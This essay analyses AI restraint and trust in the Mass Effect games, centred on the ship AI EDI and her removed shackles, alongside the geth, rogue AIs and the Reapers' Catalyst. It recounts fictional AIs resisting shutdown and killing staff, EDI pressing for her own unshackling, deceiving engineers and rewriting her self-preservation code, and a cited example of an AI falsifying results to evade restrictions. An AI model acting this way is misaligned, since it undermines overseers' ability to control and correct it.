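# AI Shackles in Mass Effect: Restraint and Trust in the Case of EDI

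## What the shackles are and how EDI loses them

*Mass Effect* is a trilogy of science-fiction role-playing games that the Canadian studio BioWare released in 2007, 2010 and 2012. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human officer, male or female by the player's choice, who tries to stop the Reapers, ancient machines that destroy the galaxy's advanced civilisations in a repeating cycle. Much of the play consists of conversations in which Shepard questions crew members, allies and enemies. The player picks Shepard's replies, and some of those choices decide who survives and how the story ends. The second game especially emphasises conversation and combat, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Mass Effect*.

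That game opens in 2183, according to TV Tropes' *Recap / Mass Effect 2*, with a surprise attack on Shepard's ship, the Normandy. The attackers are the Collectors, an insect-like people who serve the Reapers and abduct human colonists. Cerberus, a human-supremacist organisation led by the Illusive Man, then brings Shepard back from the dead and builds a second Normandy, the SR-2, nearly twice the size of the first. Its pilot, Jeff "Joker" Moreau, is gifted and has a disease that makes his bones break easily. He unwillingly shares the controls with an artificial intelligence called EDI, short for Enhanced Defense Intelligence. Cerberus has programmed EDI with limits, called shackles, on what she can access, what she can tell the crew and what she can do.

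### The games' rules for AI

*ME2 Codex*, a fan's copy of the second game's in-game encyclopaedia, gives the definitions that the rest of this section relies on. A virtual intelligence, or VI, is user-interface software. It can hold a convincing conversation through an avatar with a personality, but it is not self-aware, cannot learn, and does not act on its own. Shops sell VIs openly. They schedule meetings, run home computers and search the networks, and the asari, an alien people, use them to moderate the online debates by which they govern themselves. Security robots run on a very limited kind of VI that can guard an area and challenge intruders but cannot plan an ambush or treat a wound.

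An artificial intelligence, or AI, is self-aware, learns, and makes its own decisions. Creating one requires adaptive code, a long and expensive education, and a specialised quantum computer that the games call a blue box. The blue box ties an AI to a single piece of hardware, and without it only data files remain. Loading those files into another box creates a new personality, because the quantum hardware and the results of running the program vary from one box to the next. An AI also cannot travel over a communication channel or a computer network.

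So nobody can keep a backup of an AI in the ordinary sense, because a copy would have the same files but be someone else. An AI that gets past its limits also cannot escape by sending itself elsewhere, although it may still do plenty of harm from where it is. Fextralife, a game wiki, describes EDI as a quantum blue box that Cerberus made and installed on the Normandy. Her hardware is in the AI core, a room behind the medical bay.

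The law also distinguishes VIs from AIs. VIs are legal, with some restrictions (nobody may make a software emulation of a living person, though emulations of famous historical figures are common). AIs are "technically illegal" in Citadel space, the region under the Citadel Council, an interstellar government of several species. *ME3 Codex*, a copy of the third game's encyclopaedia, attributes the ban to the example of the geth, machines that won a war against the quarians who built them. According to the Mass Effect wiki on Fandom, the Citadel peoples worried about AI before the geth became sentient. The wiki also describes a scene from *Citadel*, an add-on to the third game, in which an archive shows the ban in force in 1896, the year the geth war ended. Three armed officers face three unarmed robots that house the last AIs on the Citadel, the station where the Council sits. One robot protests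 that the authorities have not yet heard its appeal. An officer answers that the Council will never overturn its own edict, and the officers shoot all three robots.

The ban has exceptions, which may be why the Codex uses the word "technically". By 2183 the Council had licensed four corporations to develop AI for research. Governments that did such work without permission risked punishment. In 2165 the Alliance, which represents humanity, incurred heavy fines and censure for illegal AI research at a facility called Sidon. Advocacy groups in the games oppose the ban. They hold that an AI is a living, conscious being with the same claim to rights as an organic one, and they object to the word "artificial", preferring "synthetic".

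None of these rules has a separate category for shackled AIs. A shackled AI is still self-aware and still learns, so it remains an AI, and EDI is illegal even with her shackles. Cerberus, which works in secret and ignores the Council, limited her for its own reasons.

### EDI's limits

TV Tropes' *Characters / Mass Effect 2 Normandy Crew* describes several levels of programming controls that keep EDI from rebelling, colloquially and collectively called "shackles". EDI calls them "blocks". The limits concern the ship's systems, information, and conduct towards the crew, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

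Accounts conflict on which of the ship's systems EDI can use, even within a single TV Tropes page. One entry there gives her access only to the weapons and the communications array, while another says Cerberus confines her to cyberwarfare during battle. Fextralife lists her role as electronic-warfare defence, and a short Fandom article calls her a source of information and a cyberwarfare defence. The game's Codex entry on the Normandy SR-2 gives her a broader but less exactly defined role, in which she "coordinates many of the ship's combat functions" and can assist the human pilot or even take his place.

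The Codex entry reads better as a description of what Cerberus designed EDI to do. It cannot be a list of what the shackles permit, because she is unable to take over the ship until Joker lets her. The entry also does not list weapons or communications among her functions, so only one line on a fan page supports the claim that she ran them. The other accounts support cyberwarfare, which also fits an earlier scene in which Shepard's team walks into a trap on a Collector ship and EDI holds her own in cyberwarfare against Harbinger, a Reaper. Combat electronics is the safest description of what she ran, though the Codex wording leaves room for more.

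EDI could also talk with the crew through terminals all over the ship and watch the bridge through cameras. All The Tropes' *Mass Effect 2/Tropes G-M* reproduces an exchange in which she reprimands Joker, whom she calls "Mr. Moreau", for smearing grease on the cameras, and he tells the others that "it" is just mad about the blurred footage.

The limits on information are easier to establish because EDI mentions them. There were blocks on her databases, and the best guide to what they hid is what she volunteers once they are gone. This is mostly information about Cerberus, such as how it organises its people, where its money comes from and how it built the ship. Withholding it protected Cerberus from the crew, Shepard included, and it is hard to see how it would also have protected the crew from a dangerous machine. So at least some of the shackles were ordinary corporate secrecy, and it makes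 sense to distinguish these from the limits that Cerberus could defend on grounds of safety.

The only forbidden action the sources mention is harming the crew. The evidence for this is a remark EDI makes after her release.

Even within these limits, EDI had opinions. Another EDI article on Fandom calls her a "soulless machine" at this stage, but its own anecdotes suggest otherwise. When Joker threatened to flash the AI core (overwrite its software), she wanted him fired, and she was not satisfied when he protested that he had been joking. There is little sign that the shackles removed her preferences, though they limited how she could act on them.

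### The release

The crisis begins with an identification device, an IFF ("identification friend or foe"), that Shepard has taken from a dead Reaper. Shepard hopes it will let the Normandy reach the Collectors through the Omega-4 relay, one of the giant structures that send ships across the galaxy in an instant. EDI needs time to integrate the device with the ship. In *Mass Effect Retrospective 29*, the critic Shamus Young (2016) describes what happens next with some exasperation. The player opens the galaxy map, perhaps only to look at it, and a scene starts by itself. EDI reports that the device is ready for testing, and Shepard leaves on the shuttle with the entire combat team for a destination that is never revealed.

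Once the device comes online, it disables the Normandy's engines and defences and transmits the ship's position to the Collectors, according to Super Cheats' *IFF Installation*. A Collector ship arrives and its crew boards the Normandy. Young writes that EDI might have mounted a defence, but the safeguards keep her from controlling the ship directly. She wants Joker to remove them, and TV Tropes calls her "quite pushy" about it once she sees the opportunity. Joker, who has complained about her for most of the game and once called her "ship cancer", does not want to. But the ship cannot run or fight, and EDI has nobody else to ask.

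The player now controls Joker, who is unfit for a fight. He leaves the cockpit and passes a Praetorian, one of the Collectors' large war creatures, which has broken onto the command deck. He slips into the laboratory and climbs down a maintenance shaft to Deck 3. EDI guides him around the Collectors by lighting strips of floor. She could therefore control at least some of the lighting before he freed her, so "only cyberwarfare" is not quite literally true.

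On Deck 3 a crewman offers to cover Joker, but something soon throws the crewman across the room. According to Fextralife's walkthrough, Joker then sees a Scion, another Collector creature, force the crew member Kelly Chambers into the lift. He then goes through the medical bay to the AI core, where he unlocks EDI.

In Gamer Guides' *Point of No Return*, Joker then climbs down again to engineering, stands still until EDI tells him the Collectors have moved on, and goes upstairs to a terminal for the engine controls. The walkthroughs place the unlocking at the core, so the terminal presumably gets the engines running again or gives her control of them. EDI then blows the remaining Collectors out of the airlock and the Normandy escapes, but the Collectors have taken everyone else who was on board.

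The player cannot refuse to free EDI, because the decision is Joker's and the writers have scripted it. Super Cheats lists the sequence as mandatory, with no other mission available once it is due. Neither that guide nor Gamer Guides describes a way to continue with EDI still shackled, and a player who moves too early in engineering fails the mission. The conversation afterwards does not affect the plot either. The serious choice at this point is when to rescue the kidnapped crew. According to Fextralife, a player who sets off at once can save them all, while one who completes between one and three other missions first will lose half of them. The player also chooses Shepard's attitude to EDI, and can have Shepard treat her as equipment for the whole game.

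### After the release

The most obvious change is that EDI now has full access to the Normandy's systems. Joker gave her this access, and she keeps it after crew members return to their posts, though they mostly get advice from her. Young found it odd that the ship could still operate with its whole crew gone, and guessed that the release had made EDI able to run it alone. TV Tropes' contributors likewise think an unshackled EDI can do the work of most of the human crew. They note that she has to in the last part of the game, although she and Joker both remark that the ship flies better when they work together. EDI now speaks of the Normandy's parts as her body, and compares the change to taking off gloves after wearing them all one's life.

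She also starts to talk about her makers. A fan collection, *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020), includes the conversation from *Mass Effect 2* in which she tells Shepard that "Jeff's actions have released the blocks on my databases" and offers "full disclosure on a number of topics". She explains that Cerberus works in isolated cells whose members cannot recognise those of another cell. The people aboard the Normandy are the Lazarus cell, under Operator Miranda Lawson, a member of Shepard's team. The whole organisation has about 150 agents and operators in three cells, and the Illusive Man never allows more than a dozen operations at once, because he likes to oversee them personally.

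Cerberus takes in several billion credits a year from legitimate front businesses and, it appears, from wealthy backers in the Alliance's military industry. It encouraged the Alliance to develop the first Normandy jointly with the turians, an alien people, which let humans study turian warship design. Cerberus then built the second Normandy from copies of the plans, with parts from thousands of suppliers.

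EDI learns a lot about her employer, but her knowledge is incomplete because the release only opened files she already held, and some information was never in them. She inferred the income figure from spending trends, and she admits that she has no solid data on the organisation's material or financial resources.

EDI also starts calling Joker, the pilot, "Jeff". Until the attack she called him "Mr. Moreau", and TV Tropes dates the first "Jeff" to just after the Collectors take the crew. Joker starts calling her "she" instead of "it". They already sound like colleagues in the conversation about Cerberus, where he claims that the Illusive Man still collects royalties on the paper clip and she tells Shepard that this is a joke.

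When the others return and learn what Joker has done, Miranda is displeased, and EDI answers with a reassurance that bears more directly on the shackles than anything else she says. It survives in two paraphrases by fans. In TV Tropes' version, she is loyal because, even if she had no blocks to prevent her from hurting the crew, they are her friends. In Fandom's version, she regards the crew as friends and would not betray them even if she could. Neither is a transcript, so the word "friends" may not be hers. The conditional wording is more reliable, since in both versions she would not harm them even if she were able to. Someone with no restrictions left would have no reason to put it that way.

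If the paraphrases are accurate, Joker only partly freed EDI. He gave her control of the ship and opened her databases, but left in place at least one rule, against hurting the people on board. That makes it harder to read her later good behaviour as that of a free machine. The two versions also differ on how strong the rule is. TV Tropes' wording covers physical harm, while Fandom's "even if she could" would seem to rule out betrayal of any kind. This broader rule is harder to reconcile with her having just told Shepard her builders' secrets.

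## The case for restraint

According to TV Tropes' *Mass Effect 2 Normandy Crew*, almost everyone aboard the Normandy worries aloud that EDI will turn on them, even with EDI shackled. They have reason to worry, because the peoples of the games have known thinking machines for about three centuries and much of that experience has been bad. It supports three fears: that a machine will want to hurt people, that an outsider will take over one that doesn't want to, and that a machine will do terrible harm by following a badly worded instruction. Shackles like EDI's would help more with some of these than with others.

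### The geth revolt

According to the official history in *ME3 Codex*, the quarians built the geth about 300 years ago as "tools of labor and war" and tried to exterminate them once they began to evolve by themselves. The geth won the war that followed, and the ban on AI is based on their example.

The quarians had not set out to build an AI. A single geth has only rudimentary animal instincts, but geth become more intelligent as more of them gather, and a group can reason and plan as well as any organic people. The games site Giant Bomb summarises the explanation given by Tali'Zorah, a young quarian engineer who joins Shepard in the first game. The quarians let geth in groups share certain low-level functions, which freed capacity for abstract thought, and did not realise where this would lead. For someone who favours restraint, this may be the most worrying part of the story, because a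 law against creating AIs does little to stop people who do not know they are creating one.

The quarians lost their home world because of the mistake. About 17 million of them now live in the Migrant Fleet, a flotilla of fifty thousand ships, and other species look down on them for having made the geth. Their immune systems are so weak that they spend their lives in sealed suits. Tali's mother died of an airborne virus, which Tali treats as an ordinary hazard of life in the fleet. The asari also had a disaster with an AI, Tallaris, which Fandom lists among the games' rogue machines. They had to destroy a whole colony to stop it. Losses on this scale are a strong argument for caution, since they outweigh the useful work a people gives up by limiting its machines too much.

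Tali admits that the quarians attacked first. In her account, which the Mass Effect Wiki summarises, they struck to stop the geth before a war could start, and underestimated how far the geth had developed. Shepard can answer that this was attempted genocide, and the Codex's word "exterminate" supports that charge. But Tali could accept the criticism and still believe in restraint. By the time the quarians tried to limit the geth, their only option was to kill them, and the geth were strong enough to win. If the quarians had restricted how many geth could link up while the geth were still simple machines, they would not have needed to kill any. The geth give a different account of the war, but it does not affect this point about timing.

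### Tali's argument about need

Tali also has a more general argument that does not depend on who started the war. She points out that synthetics do not have the needs or drives of biological creatures, so they have no use for organics and no reason to trade resources or information with them.

The argument looks stronger when compared with how organic peoples get along. The volus, a species of traders, joined the turians' state centuries ago and in effect exchanged their commercial skill for military protection. This gives the turians a reason to protect the volus even when they feel no goodwill towards them. If Tali is right, machines would have no such reason to protect anyone, and organics who lived beside a stronger machine people would depend entirely on its goodwill.

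Tali's argument shows that machines would be indifferent to organics, but not that they would be a threat. She uses it to explain why the geth shut themselves away beyond the Perseus Veil, a dark nebula, where they stayed until shortly before the first game. Machines with no use for their neighbours can leave them alone. To show that they are dangerous, she also needs to claim that the two sides will want the same territory or materials, or that they will fear each other. Her premise also fits some machines better than others, because builders partly decide what a machine needs. Cerberus put EDI in a warship with a human crew, and she flies it better with Joker's help.

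### The AI on the Citadel

A rogue AI in the first game makes the case for restraint more frightening than Tali's argument does. Gamepressure's walkthrough describes how Shepard finds a gambling machine in the Citadel's Flux casino that someone has reprogrammed to transfer money to an account. Shepard traces the signal to a room behind a shop on the Presidium, the district where the station's banks are, and discovers that the thief is an AI. It tells Shepard that "all organics must destroy or control synthetic life forms", then arms a self-destruct device that could blow up much of the district. Shepard has to shoot out a power junction or disarm the device before time runs out.

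The AI is willing to kill many bystanders, which is about as clear a case of hostility as the games offer. Its opinion of organics is also accurate for the Citadel, where the authorities had shot the station's last known AIs without hearing their appeal. An AI that expects to die once anyone finds it has little reason to hold back.

The player cannot discover whether a better offer would have changed the AI's mind. According to RPG Site's walkthrough, Shepard can keep the conversation looping, but the AI arms the device as soon as Shepard threatens it or stops talking. Because the writers gave the player no way to succeed, the episode is poor evidence that negotiation with such a machine must fail. It better supports the claim that a hidden AI with money and explosives is dangerous whatever its reasons. Shackles could have kept the AI from obtaining either, but only if someone had known it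 existed.

### The VI on the Moon

EDI's own origins give the crew a more direct reason to fear her. In the first game, an Alliance admiral asks Shepard to deal with a VI that runs a military training ground on Earth's Moon and no longer responds to shutdown commands. It has taken control of the drones and gun turrets there and, according to TV Tropes, killed personnel who tried to disconnect it. Shepard has to clear three bunkers and destroy the VI's hardware in each. The VI responds with toxic gas, then energy barriers across the doorways, then more drones. After Shepard destroys the last of the hardware, the terminals repeatedly display a string of binary digits that spells "HELP".

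An ordinary VI does not rebel, so something had happened to this one. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the mission's journal entry hints that someone sabotaged it deliberately to make it sentient. In the second game, a conversation with EDI more or less confirms that the VI came from an experiment in "controllable" AI. According to a Cerberus report in the third game, Cerberus created EDI by modifying the VI with technology salvaged from Sovereign, a Reaper that Shepard had fought. EDI admits this if Shepard asks.

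Cerberus had built Reaper technology into the AI it shackled, and an earlier version of her had killed people. These facts are a far better reason for limits than the corporate secrecy that explains the blocks on her databases. They would justify caution even in someone who liked EDI.

It is less clear how much the killings reveal about EDI herself, because an AI's identity depends on its hardware and the accounts leave out how much of the old hardware Cerberus kept. The plea for help also suggests that the VI was frightened, or at least that the writers wanted players to wonder whether it was. An advocate of restraint can accept this, since a frightened machine that controls gun turrets is still dangerous. The failure of the Moon experiment is harder for that advocate to answer, because the experiment was itself an attempt at control, which gives reason to doubt Cerberus's controls as well.

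The geth, the Citadel AI and the Moon VI all turned to violence when people tried to switch them off or when they expected people to try. If self-aware machines generally resist being switched off, their makers need to decide what the machines can control before anyone tries to do so. Limiting their access is an effective safeguard. Without the turrets and drones, the Moon VI could hardly have stopped the staff from disconnecting it.

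Such limits reduce the harm a hostile machine can do, but they do not make it less hostile and may make it more so, since control by organics is half of what the Citadel AI complained about. They also work only as long as the people around the machine keep them in place. EDI could not remove her own shackles, but she pressed Joker to do it while the ship was under attack, and he gave in. A hostile AI in her position could have made the same request.

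### Capture by an outsider

*Overlord*, a 2010 add-on to the second game, presents a danger that does not depend on EDI's character. It takes place at a Cerberus research project on the planet Aite, where a scientist named Archer has tried to gain influence over the geth by joining the mind of his autistic brother, David, to a VI. According to CBR, David's grasp of complicated mathematical sequences let him communicate with the geth in their own language.

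The experiment works, and then the VI overpowers David's mind. It takes control of the project's captive geth, jams the station's communications and tries to transmit itself off the planet through a satellite dish, which Shepard has to destroy. In an earlier log reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, Archer had told worried staff that handling live geth carried "some risk" but that the rewards were much greater. Afterwards he tells Shepard that they could not have accounted for every possibility. Even the safeguards cause trouble, because overriding the project's emergency lockdown requires all three of its heads, and only Archer is still alive. Shepard must go to two other stations and carry out the overrides by hand.

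Later the hybrid of man and VI hacks Shepard's implants, cuts Shepard off from the squad and replays David's memories in virtual reality. Shepard finds David, trapped in a machine, only at the bottom of the station. The hybrid then tries to upload itself to the Normandy in orbit, and if Shepard does not stop it, EDI goes rogue against her will. A player who completes the mission never sees this happen. The possibility is still hard for EDI's defenders to answer, because her loyalty would offer no protection once somebody else controlled her.

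The more of the ship EDI runs, the more an intruder gains by capturing her. Shackles can limit that gain. Someone who took over an AI confined to electronic warfare could do serious damage, but a human pilot would still control the engines. However, shackles would not prevent the takeover, and they might make it easier by limiting how an AI can defend herself and her ship. EDI's shackles kept her from taking control of the Normandy when the Collectors boarded it. After the shackles were removed, Cerberus tried to retake the ship by remote signal, and she blocked the attempt.

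Who sets the limits also matters. Cerberus designed EDI's shackles, so they protect the crew only as long as Cerberus wants the crew protected. Tali is already suspicious of Cerberus when she joins the crew in the second game, and learning that its ship has an AI disturbs her further. Depending on what Shepard did in the first game, she can recall that Cerberus once thought it a good idea to enslave the rachni, spacefaring insects that had threatened every species in Citadel space.

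### The Intelligence and its instructions

The worst disaster in the trilogy begins with an AI that had permission to act. The Leviathans, huge sea creatures who ruled the galaxy before the Reapers existed, built it. One of them tells Shepard the story in the fan transcript *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*. The Leviathans kept lesser species in thrall and lived on their tribute. But "tribute does not flow from a dead race", and those species repeatedly built machines that destroyed them.

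The Leviathans therefore built an Intelligence with a mandate "to preserve life at any cost". It created an army of pawns to gather data from across the galaxy and studied how civilisations develop. Then it turned on its makers without warning, slaughtered most of them and used what it took from them to make the first Reaper, Harbinger. It has harvested the galaxy's advanced species in cycles ever since.

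The Intelligence describes its task differently when it meets Shepard at the end of the trilogy, where it calls itself the Catalyst. In the transcript of that scene from *Mass Effect 3*, it says that its makers wanted it to oversee relations between organics and synthetics and to bring peace between them. Its early efforts always ended in conflict. It came to believe that conflict was inevitable, and explains why:

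- Organics build synthetics to improve their own lives.
- The improvements reach a limit unless organics allow the synthetics to evolve.
- Synthetics that evolve will surpass their creators, and the two sides will fight.
- Without intervention, the synthetics would eventually destroy all organic life.

So the Reapers harvest advanced civilisations before this can happen, preserve them in Reaper form and leave younger species to develop. The third step in this argument is weak because the Intelligence gives no reason why machines that surpass their makers would fight them.

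Both versions of the instruction permit the harvest. An order to preserve life "at any cost" does not define preservation, and the Intelligence counts a people as preserved once it has killed them and stored them in a Reaper. An order to bring peace does not require both sides to survive. The Leviathans' wording fits the Intelligence's behaviour better, because a machine that cared only about ending conflict would not need to store anyone. Neither version exempts the Leviathans. The Intelligence tells Shepard that they had failed to understand they were part of the problem, and it claims to be carrying out their request. The Leviathan insists that "there was no mistake" and that the Intelligence "still serves its purpose."

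The Intelligence did not act out of hatred, so a search for hostile motives would have found nothing. Limits on its actions might have helped. The Leviathans could have forbidden it to raise an army or to carry out any plan without their consent. They did neither because they saw it as "simply another tool". Limits like EDI's on what it could disclose would have been useless or harmful, since the Leviathans needed to hear more from their machine, above all what it was planning. And an intelligence ordered to succeed no matter what would have had strong reason to look for a way around any limit.

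Tawsif Ahmed's *AI Alignment Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the story to real AI. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Ahmed retells an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI tasked with making humans smile starts giving them hormone injections. When its creator reprograms it to stop, it falsifies its results, gets around the new restriction and carries on, eventually fixing people's facial muscles in a permanent smile. Ahmed sees the same pattern in the Intelligence and concludes that safety measures must exist before anyone builds an AI that can think as humans do. To the objection that such "tiger parenting" would stunt the technology, he replies that humans have committed enough atrocities already and should not create something capable of worse.

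The obvious reply is that the Leviathans did take precautions, since they created the Intelligence as a safety measure after watching machines destroy one species after another. Their failure is a warning about what to ask of a powerful machine and how much freedom to give it, and a general call for safety measures settles neither question. Yudkowsky's example is more instructive about shackles because the creator in it restricts the AI, and the AI evades the restriction.

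Superjump's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* compares the Reapers to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips improves its own intelligence until it can turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories. It is not malicious, but nobody can bargain with it. According to the essay, the Reapers are frightening for the same reason, since they care about human survival as little as a person out walking cares about ants. In the essay's view, BioWare weakened this effect by making Sovereign taunt Shepard like an ordinary villain.

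The Intelligence supports part of this reading when it compares the Reapers to a fire, which burns without being at war with anything. But it is more open to persuasion than a paperclip maximiser, which would never concede that its method had failed. The Intelligence concedes this in its last conversation with Shepard, though only after countless harvests, and lets a human choose the new solution.

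Superjump also offers EDI as an example of friendly AI, and attributes her friendliness to controls her creators built in to encourage cooperation and limit the harm she could do. One of these controls kept her away from the ship's critical systems. She stayed friendly after Joker removed it, so it cannot be what made her friendly. A defender of the essay could point to her reported remark that she still had blocks against hurting the crew. If that is right, the crew was safe without the limits on her access, but nobody tested whether they would also be safe without those blocks.

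## The case for trust

Any blocks EDI kept after her release concerned only the people on board, not Cerberus, which had built both her and the ship. Her break with Cerberus is therefore better evidence of what she wants than her good behaviour towards the crew is.

### EDI and Cerberus

By the third game, Cerberus has sided with the Reapers, which Fandom gives as the reason EDI rebels. According to TV Tropes, she cuts ties with her makers and joins the Alliance. She also blocks Cerberus's attempt to retake the Normandy.

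A selfish AI might have done some of this too. If Cerberus had recovered the ship, it could have put the shackles back on, so EDI had her own freedom to defend. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for her joining the Alliance, because the law there bans machines like her. She did protect herself by passing as a VI while Alliance engineers refitted the ship, and someone who favours restraint can fairly point out that she successfully deceived them.

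EDI also had a good opportunity to desert. She was alone with Joker on a warship she could probably run by herself, but she stayed, helped Shepard go after the missing crew, and afterwards went back to giving advice.

The general argument for trusting EDI is that a rule's writer has to imagine the situations in which it will apply, and Cerberus did this badly. Its limits on EDI left the Normandy helpless when the Collectors boarded, and nobody at Cerberus seems to have planned for a time when Cerberus itself would be the danger. An AI that simply obeyed its builders would have handed the ship back. EDI cared what happened to particular people, which gave her a reason to do the right thing in a situation that no rule covered.

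Joker, like EDI, worked for Cerberus and then left it. As the pilot, he could have killed everyone aboard at any time, and the crew accept that risk because they know him. A defender of EDI can ask why knowing her should count for less, now that she has had the same power and used it well.

One objection is that EDI's loyalty is narrow. She is attached to Joker, Shepard and the crew, but that does not protect anyone outside this group of a few dozen people. Even a crude rule against killing would cover strangers. The case for trust is therefore stronger for the people on the Normandy than for the rest of the galaxy.

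### The self-preservation code

In the third game, EDI tells Shepard that she is changing the part of her programming that governs self-preservation. The Reapers repel her because they are devoted only to their own survival. Joker risked his life to free her. She would risk her existence for him, and she wants her core programming to reflect this.

In this scene EDI is already attached to Joker, finds that her programming does not match that attachment, and changes the programming. If Cerberus had written devotion to Joker into her code, her willingness to die for him would show only that the code worked. Because the attachment came first, the scene is the clearest example in the games of an AI being loyal for its own reasons.

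*Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* treats the conversation as crucial because, in its reading, EDI can rewrite her core code independently, unlike the Reapers and the Intelligence that directs them. The Intelligence's last scene gives this some support, since the Intelligence leaves the choice of a new solution to Shepard. But the scene does not show whether the Intelligence is unable to change its purpose or only unwilling.

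The change also bears on the case for restraint, because the geth and the rogue machines on the Citadel and the Moon were fighting to survive, and EDI has deliberately weakened that motive in herself. She has not gone as far as accepting shutdown. Her willingness to risk her existence to save Joker does not mean she would let a frightened Alliance officer end it for no good reason.

Because EDI can edit herself, the leftover blocks may not truly constrain her. If she can rewrite something as basic as self-preservation, she can perhaps also remove a rule against hurting the crew. The rule would then hold only because she lets it, and her good behaviour would again be evidence of good character. This argument requires that she can reach the code containing the block, which the games leave open.

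An advocate of restraint would find the same ability alarming. An AI that can make herself more willing to die for a friend can presumably also make herself less willing, and no outsider could be sure of noticing the change. The best reply is that EDI tells Shepard what she is doing and why, which gives Shepard a chance to object, whereas the Intelligence turned on the Leviathans without giving them that chance.

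### The geth records

EDI is one machine with an unusually friendly crew, whereas the geth are a whole people. Players learn the geth side of the war with the quarians mainly from Legion, a geth unit that Shepard finds aboard a dead Reaper in the second game. Legion is one body housing 1,183 geth programs, which reason together and speak as "we". The geth built it to deal with organics outside geth territory. EDI names it after the demons in the Gospel of Mark who say that they are many.

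In the third game, Legion helps Shepard enter the geth's shared network, where Shepard sees records of how the war began. A geth asks its owner whether it has a soul. The quarians treat the question as a malfunction and move to shut all the geth down. Some quarians refuse and defend the machines. The geth fight back, win, and let the surviving quarians leave.

Tali had already admitted that her people struck first. The records show that the geth meant no harm beforehand and that quarians disagreed about what they owed the machines. So the conflict was more than the simple one between organics and synthetics that both the Citadel AI and the Intelligence describe.

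The quarians had also tried restraint. They built safeguards into the geth, meant to guarantee that the machines would never become sentient. The safeguards failed as the quarians relied more on the geth and networked more of them. Tali can no longer say that nobody thought of limits, though she can still reply that better ones would have worked. The quarians' only plan if the safeguards failed was to exterminate the geth.

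These are the geth's own records, and Shepard sees them when the geth badly need allies, but two of the main points have other support. Tali confirms that the quarians struck first, and the Migrant Fleet's survival confirms that the geth stopped, since the fleet would have been an easy target at any time in the next three centuries. Still, the geth spared the survivors only after most of the quarian population had died, and they can hardly expect to be judged only by their decision to stop.

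The geth's later treatment of Rannoch may be the most surprising evidence in their favour. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming moments from Mass Effect 3* reproduces a passage from the games' official site that describes the geth as caretakers of the planet. They worked to repair its ecology, restored old buildings and kept up some farmland. Tali's argument about need does not easily explain why the geth, who do not eat, tended fields for people who had tried to destroy them.

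### The choice at Rannoch

In the third game, the player must decide how much weight to give this history. The geth have been building a vast structure to house all their programs together. The quarians, hoping to win back Rannoch, attack and destroy the structure and many of the programs inside. Because geth think better in greater numbers, the loss makes the survivors less intelligent. Facing extinction, they let the Reapers take control of them in return for upgrades.

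This is the weakest point in the case for the geth. They had turned down an earlier Reaper offer because they believed that every form of life should determine its own future. (A minority, whom Legion calls heretics, accepted it and fought Shepard in the first game.) Under enough pressure, the majority gave up that principle, and their fleet became a weapon for the Reapers, who were everyone's enemy. A defender can say that organics also do desperate things when someone is trying to wipe them out, and that the quarians created the emergency. Both points are fair, but the fleet was no less dangerous to those in its path.

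Shepard rescues Legion from a geth warship, where the Reapers have been using it to broadcast their control signal. Shepard later destroys the Reaper that is directing the geth from Rannoch. Without that Reaper, the geth are nearly defenceless, and the quarian fleet closes in. Legion then proposes to upload the Reaper upgrades to all geth, without the Reapers' control. The upgrades would make each geth a full individual and allow the geth to defend themselves again.

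If Shepard lets the upload go ahead and the quarians keep shooting, the geth destroy them, and Tali falls to her death from a cliff. If Shepard stops it, the quarians destroy the geth. In this less well-known ending, Legion attacks Shepard to try to finish the upload, and dies. Legion's loyalty to Shepard was real, but it came second to the survival of its people.

The third outcome is peace. Shepard and Tali persuade the quarians to hold their fire while Legion completes the upload. The code is incomplete, so Legion has to spread its own programs among the geth to finish the upload, which ends its existence as Legion. In its last moments it says "I" instead of "we", and Tali answers yes to the old question about the soul.

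This ending depends on several decisions across the second and third games, and above all on whether Legion is alive. In the second game, Shepard brings Legion aboard switched off, as a captured enemy, and can sell it to Cerberus for research or leave it in storage. A player who does either, or who begins with the third game, meets a geth VI in its place and cannot make peace. Legion can also die in the final mission of the second game, with the same result.

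So the best outcome requires Shepard to have taken a chance on Legion before there was much reason to, when every other geth Shepard had met had opened fire. Unlike EDI's story, this shows that waiting for proof is also risky, because by the time the proof would be useful, the only one who could have helped may be dead or in a Cerberus laboratory. However, the writers chose to make this gamble succeed, and they could as easily have had Legion sabotage the ship.

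After the peace, the geth help the quarians resettle, and some enter the quarians' suits to strengthen the wearers' immune systems. TV Tropes explains this generosity by the geth's original purpose. The quarians built them to serve, they defended themselves after becoming self-aware, and they returned to serving when the fighting stopped. If that is right, the geth are trustworthy partly because of how the quarians designed them, much as Superjump's essay argued about EDI. This would still be an argument against shackles, since the geth's purpose survived three centuries without enforcement.

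### The writers and the critics

The geth became sympathetic partly because of how players responded to them. Drew Karpyshyn, lead writer of the first two games, told Kotaku Australia that Legion "was never originally planned" and that the geth were going to move to the margins of the story. The studio also had to make up for a plot about the rachni that it lacked the time and money to develop. BioWare therefore did not start with a thesis about AI that called for the geth to change from enemies to possible friends.

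Chris L'Etoile wrote Legion for the second game, and Sylvia Feketekuty and Trick Weekes (then credited as Patrick) wrote the character for the third. Weekes has said that the team wanted to avoid the usual fictional AI, "all but a human brain that happens to be in a robot". They liked the idea of an intelligence that forms by consensus and grows as more members join. Feketekuty described Legion as an "anonymous collective going out on its own" that could rejoin the other geth at will.

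This aim makes the geth a harder test of trust than EDI. She jokes, takes offence and grows fond of people, so a player can judge her much as they would a colleague. Legion has no sense of humour and, for most of the story, no self in the ordinary sense. Anyone who trusts it must rely on what it does and how it explains itself.

In *Mass Effect Retrospective 21* (2015), Young thinks Legion's explanations are a large part of why players like it. He acknowledges the appeal of its cool voice and the unexplained piece of Shepard's old armour on its chest. He also counts it as a rare robot without "Pinocchio Syndrome", the wish to become human. But he thinks the overlooked reason is that Legion is "a character made almost entirely out of worldbuilding". It answers questions the first game raised, and Young had wanted to hear the geth's side since Tali told hers.

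If Young is right, Legion persuades by filling a gap in the player's knowledge. This is a respectable way to earn trust, but a limited one, because a well-informed enemy could do the same. Young also cannot see why the geth would disagree with each other, since they share the same hardware and priorities and spend most of their time in the same servers. But they disagree seriously enough to split over the Reapers, so Legion's good faith does not guarantee anyone else's, even among machines that look interchangeable.

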